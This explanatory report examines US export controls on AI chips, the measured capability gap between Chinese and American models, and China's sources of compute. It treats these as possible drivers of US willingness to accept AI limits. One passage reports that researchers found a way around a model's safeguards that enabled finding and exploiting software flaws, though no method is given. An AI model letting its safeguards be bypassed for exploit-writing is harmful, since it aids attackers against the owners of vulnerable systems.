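# US export controls, Chinese AI progress, and whether fear of China can bring Washington to accept limits on AI

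## The question and the export controls behind it

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to build and run artificial intelligence, and of the machines that make those chips. These restrictions are export controls, rules that ban sales of listed goods and technology to other countries or require a license for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Chinese firms have nonetheless kept releasing strong AI models. Washington has tightened some of the controls, loosened others and, for eighteen days in June 2026, applied them to an American company's models.

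People who follow this contest disagree about what Chinese progress does to American policy. One argument holds that it could bring the United States to accept limits on AI, meaning binding or political commitments that restrict how AI is developed or used. (Talks and incident hotlines do not count by themselves.) The argument has four premises:

1. Chinese firms keep making progress in AI despite the controls.
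2. That progress makes American leaders fear that the United States will lose its lead.
3. The fear makes them willing to accept limits that they would otherwise refuse.
4. China would accept limits on terms that the United States could live with.

The argument needs all of its premises to hold. Chinese progress would change nothing if it left American leaders unmoved, and an American government eager for a deal wouldn't get one if Beijing preferred to catch up first. The premises can also work against one another. As Chinese firms get closer to the American frontier, Washington has more to fear, but Beijing may have less reason to sign a deal that keeps it in second place.

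The step from fear to limits is the most contentious. The reasoning is that a government confident of staying ahead gives something up by agreeing to slow down, while one that expects a rival to overtake it may come to see a limit on both sides as protection. This is competitive fear, the fear that a rival country will take the lead in AI. Safety fear is the fear of what AI systems or their misuse could do, whoever builds them. Safety fear gives officials a reason to want nobody to build a dangerous system, whereas competitive fear gives them a reason to want only the other side to stop. It is therefore not obvious that competitive fear could produce mutual limits without a good deal of safety fear alongside it.

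The rival view is that the same competitive fear leads to a race, in which American leaders who see China gaining will spend more, ask less of their own developers and tighten export controls. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, gives a version of this view. Many in Washington believe that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The essay argues that this belief turns talk of an arms race into a self-fulfilling prophecy. It also argues that American policy towards China has blocked an international safety regime, since no set of guardrails could work worldwide without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. It warns that a government that thought the other side was close to the goal might attack data centres, or that Beijing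 might move against Taiwan.

The essay's author opposes the controls throughout, and the evidence that they blocked an agreement is mostly that they grew while international safety work struggled. That does not show whether Washington would have accepted guardrails without the controls. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and both views could be right at different times. A government might race for as long as it thinks it can win and start to bargain once it thinks it can't. The argument for limits would then depend on how close China has to come before Washington starts to bargain, and on what the race has done in the meantime.

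### What AI chips do

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. A program combines them with an input to produce an output. Training is the search for good values for the weights. A computer feeds the model enormous quantities of text or other data, measures how far each output misses its target, and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights. Running a trained model, called inference, uses the weights to calculate an answer without changing them.

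Both jobs consist mainly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and most of those operations can happen at the same time. An ordinary processor does a few at once, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that Nvidia and AMD sell for AI, does thousands. People in the field call computing power "compute" and often measure a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same compute.

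Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips must constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip. Inference, which is running the trained model, takes far less computing for a single answer, but the total grows with every user, and models that reason at length or carry out long tasks use much more. Memory is a bottleneck in both cases because chips sit idle until the model's weights arrive. High-bandwidth memory eases the problem by sitting next to the processor and feeding it data quickly. In *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), BIS called this memory critical to both training and inference at scale.

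The United States can restrict the supply because few companies provide it and American law reaches most of them. The American companies Nvidia, AMD and Intel design the leading GPUs. TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, using machines from a handful of toolmakers, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and ASML in the Netherlands. For foreign companies, BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule, which requires an American licence for certain foreign-made goods whose production depended on American technology. In December 2024 it extended its authority to some foreign chipmaking tools that contain any American-origin chips. According to The Cairo Review, the 2022 controls pulled two allies, Japan and the Netherlands, into the dispute against their will.

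Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that two countries control about ninety per cent of frontier computing power. An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI would therefore cover most of the capacity available to build frontier models.

### Four places to apply a control

Export controls on chips apply when a seller ships them, so they make new purchases harder but don't affect chips a buyer already owns. Controls on chipmaking tools work more slowly. They target the factories China could use to replace foreign chips, so they matter most over the years when those factories would have grown.

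Neither of these stops a Chinese firm from renting chips in a data centre abroad and using them over the internet, which is known as remote access. The chips never enter China, but the results of the work done on them do. To prevent this, a government has to find out who uses a data centre and how much, which is harder than inspecting a crate at a port.

A control on models can cover the weights, since anyone who obtains a copy can run the model on their own machines, or it can cover use of the model by people who send it questions and never see the weights. Controls on weights can do little about an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights for anyone with enough hardware to run. Controls on use face a different problem, distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a more capable one and so copies some of what that model does without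 access to its weights.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

BIS began on 7 October 2022 by adding advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to its control list and requiring licences for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. The same package restricted chipmaking equipment and the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese chip factories. BIS would normally refuse licences to supply Chinese-owned factories making logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres or below, the denser and newer generations (a "presumption of denial"). It would decide case by case on licences for factories in China owned by multinationals.

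In BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials justified the controls on military and human-rights grounds, saying that China used advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. At a public briefing six days later, on 13 October, BIS gave a wider reason, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). It tied the rules to a September speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and to his aim to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies.

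These aims affect the argument about fear differently. A good Chinese chatbot doesn't mean the policy has failed if the purpose is to keep chips out of weapons programmes. But if the purpose is the largest possible lead, every strong Chinese model counts against the policy, and officials should worry about a shrinking lead.

A year later BIS moved to close workarounds. Under the 2022 rule a chip needed a licence only if it combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips, so manufacturers could keep selling fast chips by slowing the links. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (BIS, 2023) summarises the changes of 17 October 2023, which removed link speed from the test and added a threshold for performance density, the computing power packed into a given area of chip. BIS also began to require licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies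 with headquarters in China, because a Chinese firm could otherwise buy through a foreign subsidiary. The stated aim was still military, but BIS now also aimed to close loopholes. It asked for comments on the risks from companies that rent out computing power, but wrote no general rule on remote access until 16 November 2026.

The package of 2 December 2024 targeted China's ability to make its own chips. It covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory, and it added 140 organisations to the Entity List, which names parties that sellers need a licence to supply with specified goods. BIS said its two primary objectives were to slow China's development of advanced AI that could "change the future of warfare" and to impair the growth of a Chinese semiconductor industry that could do without foreign suppliers. Slowing Chinese AI had become an explicit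 goal, though the reason given was still military.

An essay in the Cairo Review disputes that reason, arguing that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces. It also argues that American officials have misunderstood China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology is supposed to serve military ends. This is a fair objection to the idea that the leading Chinese developers work for the army. It is a weaker objection to the concern BIS described, which was about what a capable model could be used for, including designing cyberweapons. An army can use a model that a civilian company built, especially if the company has published the weights.

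Until then the controls had mostly concerned China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The AI Diffusion Framework, which BIS announced on 13 January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, would have extended them worldwide. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes controls on advanced chips and on the weights of certain closed models, meaning models whose developers do not release the weights. The framework would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing terms. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarises its purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers and countries that accepted safety and security conditions.

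Most of the framework's requirements never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. BIS justified the decision in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) by saying that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and offended dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. BIS still aimed to hold China back, and on the same day it warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips and of letting American chips train or run Chinese models. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control on model weights, only in November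 2026.

In April 2025 the administration stopped exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers to comply with the earlier limits. The H20 is useful mainly for inference, and The Cairo Review reports that supporters of the controls saw it as the last chokepoint in hardware because reasoning systems and AI agents depend on inference. That summer the administration reversed the decision and agreed to license H20 sales to China.

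On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further, announcing that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a considerably more powerful Nvidia chip. He allowed the sales in exchange for 25 per cent of the revenue, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that, under a rule in force from 15 January 2026, BIS judges them case by case. The seller must show that the exports will not reduce the chip production capacity available to American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. According to the law firm Fenwick, sellers must also verify that nobody will use the chips to give prohibited users remote access to a model trained on them.

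The stated aim had also changed. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which Chinese progress frightens Washington. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models around the start of 2025 and drew a great deal of American attention, yet within a year the administration was offering China better chips. A government preoccupied with losing its lead would be unlikely to do that unless it thought Chinese dependence on American hardware was worth more than the computing power China would gain.

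Other controls stayed in place or expanded. Quartz (2026) reported that on 31 May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences, as they had since 2023. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), by the autumn sellers of advanced GPUs needed a licence to ship to about 40 countries, or to ship anywhere to firms headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster see a clear trend towards wider controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". That seems right for the rules as a whole, but the H200 decision is a large exception.

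### The licence demand on Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models that Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, was already selling. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, its two most advanced models. The requirement covered foreigners working for Anthropic inside the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

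The worry was hacking. An American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards that would let users find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. According to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia could use the models.

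On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

This case is suggestive but weak evidence that fear can bring Washington to accept limits. The government interrupted the business of a leading American developer, at some cost, and China was part of the reason. But officials feared misuse, and their stated grounds gave no sign that they thought China was about to overtake the United States. The order restricted who could use two existing models, but it left Anthropic free to train the next one and imposed no requirements on China. It also followed an executive order of 2 June that had set up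 voluntary cooperation between the government and developers over the release of frontier models, so the administration had not been publicly planning a licensing system.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce relied on one provision for interim controls on emerging technology and another about military-intelligence users in particular countries, yet it applied the requirement to foreigners of every nationality. According to Mayer Brown, it was novel both to treat a model as a controlled item and to treat access as an export. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

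Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that a model's answers might count as a release of the technology if a rival can use them to rebuild some of the model's abilities, a process called distillation. The essay finds this argument a stretch. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct human-readable source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not count showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

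## How far Chinese models trail American ones

The capability gap is how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. It underlies the first two premises of the argument for limits, which are Chinese progress and American fear of losing the lead. Estimates from autumn 2026 range from a barely visible 3 per cent to as much as nine months. Much of the disagreement is about what to measure rather than how good the models are.

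Public debate tends to mix up four measures:

- the difference in score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks
- the number of months since an American model reached the level that the best Chinese model has now
- a Chinese model's rank among open-weight models
- the share of users' traffic that goes to Chinese models

Test scores and estimates of the lag in months are attempts to measure the capability gap. People often cite rankings of open-weight models and share of use as if they measured it too.

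The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, evaluates Chinese models because President Trump's AI Action Plan requires it, according to its parent agency, NIST. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on its release, and that its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while the strongest American ones are closed, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. A Chinese model can therefore lead the open-weight class and still trail the American frontier.

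Because of this split, an estimate of how far open models trail closed ones also roughly measures how far China trails the United States, and several of the better estimates of China's lag compare open and closed models. The match isn't exact, since Alibaba sells access to Qwen3-Max without publishing the weights, and OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b.

Share of use is an even poorer guide, because it depends heavily on price. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled about 85 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in 30 days on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to hundreds of models. That was the most of any model there. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a finding by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, that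 Chinese developers had built seven of OpenRouter's top ten models by August volume. But developers of closed models took 96 per cent of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. These figures cover different periods, so the comparison is loose, but it would fit a market in which people send bulk work to cheap models and pay more for hard tasks.

OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. Its busiest model, from DeepSeek, handled under 3 trillion tokens a day there. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hosting company Fireworks alone processes over 40 trillion a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. DeepSeek's model therefore handled about a seventh as many tokens on OpenRouter as OpenAI's service did.

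### How 3 per cent and 28 per cent can both be right

Newspapers most often quote percentages from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. It put Chinese models 6 per cent behind American ones in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). On 9 October China Daily reported that the figure had fallen to about 3 per cent.

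The October figure matches scores on LiveBench, a public set of tests. In Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 81.1 points against 83.4 for Anthropic's model, a gap of 2.3 points, or 2.8 per cent of the American score. Seven weeks later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported scores on a different measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, had 47, a gap of 18 points, or 28 per cent of the American score.

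Newer models account for some of the jump, but the percentage gap between the same two models in the same month can vary this much depending on the test. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 alongside Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the Chinese model scored 91.4 against 92.9, a gap of under 2 per cent. On a test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, it scored 41.7 against 80.1, which is 48 per cent behind. It was 63 per cent behind on building attacks from known browser flaws, and slightly ahead on one set of school mathematics problems.

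The cause is that a point is worth different amounts on easy and hard tests. CAISI deals with this by borrowing a method from examinations, called item response theory. It gives each model a capability level θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the levels and difficulties that best fit all the results. The ratio of two models' odds of solving a task is the same for every task. Suppose the better model has three times the odds of the weaker one. On an easy test where the better model solves 95 per cent of the tasks, the weaker solves 86 per cent, or 9 per cent fewer. On a hard test where the better model solves half the tasks, the weaker solves a quarter, or 50 per cent fewer, even though the difference between their levels is the same.

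So a test on which the leaders score above 80 tends to produce smaller percentages than an index on which the leader gets 65. The index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, is also broader. It gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category.

A percentage lead can still be informative if the test stays the same. The fall in Bloomberg's figure from 15 to 3 per cent is some evidence that Chinese models were catching up on LiveBench, though percentage leads also shrink when all models approach the top of a test. Mixing sources is misleading. China Daily also cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the best American model just 2.7 per cent ahead in March. Comparing that with Bloomberg's 9 per cent for May would imply that the American lead had more than tripled in two months, which is implausible.

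### Counting in months

Epoch AI measures the gap in time, using an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4 scored about 126 on it in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and finds the last day when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January.

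Epoch has estimated that the frontier advances 14 to 15 points a year on this index. At that rate, a gap of 7 points is 5.6 to 6 months. A gap of 8 points should then be more than six months, but Epoch measured it as four.

Both figures can be correct, as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. The best American scores in Epoch AI's table had stayed at about 150 from August until 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5. Looking back to that date gives a gap of five months. The strongest American model in the table when Kimi K2.6 was released was GPT-5.4 Pro, with 157.7, and the difference of 6.1 points also converts to about five months. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The difference grew to almost 8 points, or more than six months at the usual rate of progress, but the look-back gap was still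 five months because it was still measured from Gemini 3 Pro's score in November.

A gap in months, measured this way, is how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now, not how long Chinese models will need to reach today's frontier. The rate for converting points to months is valid only for Epoch's index. Using it on the 18-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index would give 14 or 15 months, while Ahmed puts the lag at up to nine.

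Other testers look back in a similar way but use different tests. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran models on 70 short hacking tasks and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack over many steps. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, matches each open model with the first closed model to reach the same Artificial Analysis score. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI estimated capability levels from benchmarks in five domains. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index restricted to cyber capability.

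| Chinese model | Source and measure | Level with | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall | not given | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
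| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | about 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Barry, Epoch's cyber index | closed frontier | 6 to 7 |

The same DeepSeek model was two months behind on one measure and eight months behind on another. CAISI's overall figures probably deserve the most weight for general capability, because CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers and included a test that it keeps private. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls, so an outside check is useful. AISI provides one for hacking, where both institutions found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. The lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 covers only cyber capability, and AISI cautions against inferring other abilities from its own cyber results.

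### What the estimates can miss

Training a model on a benchmark's questions, or on close imitations, can raise its score without improving the model much. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. But CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a software-rewriting test that CAISI built and keeps private. Z.ai appears to have tuned the model to public tests.

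These scores are weaker evidence of tuning to public tests than they look, though. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 14 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public coding test, and by 31 per cent on PortBench, which is private. But PortBench is harder, and converting the scores to odds gives Opus 4.8 an advantage of about 2.2 to 1 on both, so difficulty alone could explain the wider gap. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is stronger evidence of tuning, since the American advantage is only 1.4 to 1 on the public test and about 5 to 1 on the private one. (These ratios are rough, because PortBench measures the share of checks that a program passes rather than tasks solved.) Some tuning seems likely, but GPT-5.5 may also just be unusually good at the kind of work PortBench tests.

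Developers also choose which results to publish. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with scores on 35 benchmarks, beating Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Some outside test results were just as favorable. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding (building web pages and interfaces) in tests by the evaluator Arena.

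Kimi K3 had caught up with American models on some tasks, but it was still well behind at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the model got to step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, which the best models managed on about 20. The institutes call these results preliminary, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber level rests on a single benchmark. The results don't prove that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to other tests, because a company that cares about web design and not about hacking would get much the same profile.

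Comparing release dates can also understate the American lead, because a company may finish a model months before selling it, and CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro only with American models that were already public. For example, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025. Epoch AI observed, with data to the end of 2025, that no Chinese model had yet surpassed o3. By then the lag was about eight months from o3's release but a year from its announcement. Chinese companies also hold models back, so any correction should use the difference between American and Chinese delays, which outsiders can seldom observe.

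A backward-looking measure also takes time to reflect a sudden American advance. In April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched a model from February, so it counted as four months behind. AISI says this result doesn't predict whether open models will match the April jumps. If none has done so by February 2027, the measured gap will be at least ten months, even if Chinese models have improved steadily in the meantime.

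Finally, even if the gap in months stays steady, the difference in what the models can do grows. Mozilla estimated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla put closed models at tasks of eight to 12 hours and calculated that this length doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 4.4-month lead means closed models can do tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If closed models can do ten-hour tasks, open ones can do tasks of about six hours, a difference of four hours. Once closed models can do 40-hour tasks, the same lag leaves open models at about 23 hours, a difference of 17 hours.

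The lag in months is the right measure for a government that wants time to prepare before a rival, or anyone with enough hardware, gets a dangerous capability. If a government instead wants its models to be more capable than a rival's, it should look at the difference in capability, which can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. Mozilla also calculated that open models were improving faster than closed ones, doubling every 3.9 months. If that trend continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about a year, but little other evidence from 2026 supports that forecast.

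### Whether the gap has narrowed since 2023

Most estimates agree that the gap in months has narrowed since 2023. On Epoch AI's index, it was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Open models averaged four months behind in early 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb finds that the gap peaked at 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and was 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months on cyber tasks through most of 2025 and four to seven months by mid-2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, citing other organisations' data, also reports that the gap narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months.

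Some Chinese accounts claim that the gap has narrowed even more. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. His earlier figure is much larger than any gap Epoch measured, and his later one matches only the most favourable index.

Cloutier and colleagues argue against measuring models from every era with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its time. Old tests become so easy that they no longer separate new models, so a gap measured on them will close regardless of what happens at the frontier. This is a good reason to distrust a long run of percentages from one test. It is less of a problem for Epoch and CAISI, which fit many benchmarks together, and for estimates that compare each Chinese model with American models from the same period.

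Several Chinese companies have helped narrow the gap. CAISI named Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model in November 2025, and noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the country's frontier. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot each released a strong contender between April and July 2026. In August, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* found it puzzling that American companies had so many more resources and still couldn't pull away.

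By late November, Chinese models may have begun to fall further behind American ones. At the end of April, the best open models trailed the leader by 6 points, 54 to 60, on the Artificial Analysis index (*Recent open weights model launches*, Artificial Analysis, 2026). In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3 within 3 points of Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 then fell from third place to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By 27 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed Claude Fable 5.2 by 18 points.

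Part of that increase comes from Artificial Analysis replacing its set of tests in September, but part of it is probably real. Tom's Hardware gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 53 on the new set, so its successor's 65 would be a gain of 12 points in under three months, if Artificial Analysis made no further changes. The gap most likely shrank from more than a year in early 2024 to between four and eight months by mid-2026, and then widened in the autumn by an amount that nobody has yet measured well.

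## Where Chinese firms get their computing power

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier even though the United States restricts the chips they most want. One reason is that they still get a good deal of computing power from five sources: chips they bought before a rule took effect, weaker chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with the rules, chips made in China, smuggled chips, and remote access to data centres abroad.

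*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that these sources together provide about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The total counts mostly chips delivered by the end of 2025.

| Route | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought before the October 2022 rule | 63,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 for both legal routes |
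| Reduced-performance American chips | 400,000 | (included above) |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The range for the total runs from the sum of the low ends of the separate estimates to the sum of their high ends. That is too wide for a 90 per cent range unless the estimates all err in the same direction. ChinaTalk says it is confident only that the total is right to within an order of magnitude.

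A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. This doesn't account for memory, software or the links between chips, so two stocks of chips with the same total can be suited to quite different work.

### American chips bought legally

Before October 2022, Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's best chip, the A100, and probably bought about 198,000. An A100 does less than a third of the arithmetic of an H100, so these chips now make up about 2 per cent of ChinaTalk's total.

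Nvidia's reduced-performance chips added much more. The company made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, with roughly the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100 but slower links between chips. Chinese firms bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before BIS restricted those too. Nvidia then made the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of its better chips but unusually fast memory. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s, before the ban of April 2025. ChinaTalk considers its figures for legal purchases its most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue.

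Few H200s reached China, even though BIS moved to case-by-case licensing after President Trump's announcement of December 2025. The license conditions included a list of remote users in China, Russia and six other places. Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 of the chips, and Nvidia called a halt. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so that batch would have provided more computing power than all the chips China had bought legally since 2020.

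Beijing had also restricted imports of the H20 after Washington lifted its own ban in July 2025. Judging by its actions, Beijing most likely wants to keep a market for Chinese chips. Whatever the motive, China's shortage of computing power is partly Beijing's choice. This makes it harder to judge American controls by the strength of Chinese models, because in 2026 both governments were limiting what Chinese developers could buy.

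### Smuggled chips

Indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, according to a tally in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that total.

In the larger case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors state outright in the indictment only that $510 million worth reached China, although Epoch AI takes other passages to mean that they believe at least half of the hardware did. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that its former head's ties to Jensen Huang drew scrutiny before Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November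 2026. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found equipment equal to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, but Epoch AI's model allows that none are. Firmer evidence tends to involve smaller amounts. In the Hao Global case, for example, a plea deal indicates that 1,776 chips reached China.

Most smuggling presumably never comes to light, so Epoch AI scales up the allegations. It assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of the total, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. After discounts for false allegations and failed deliveries, this method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. A second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles and gives about 700,000. Epoch AI combines the two into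 an estimate of 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The agreement between the methods is only mildly reassuring because they use some of the same cases.

ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is lower mainly because ChinaTalk assumes fewer of the chips were Blackwells, the generation after the H100. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of a single case, when the Supermicro charges became public.

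Epoch AI says that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute, while ChinaTalk puts the share at 16 per cent. Most of the gap arises because Epoch AI leaves remote access out of its total. If ChinaTalk did the same, its figure would be 25 per cent.

Will DePue, an AI researcher, has claimed that Chinese labs trained models on Blackwell chips. His claim remains unverified. The evidence that Blackwells reached China is fairly good, but it doesn't show which companies got them or how they used them.

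### Chips made in China

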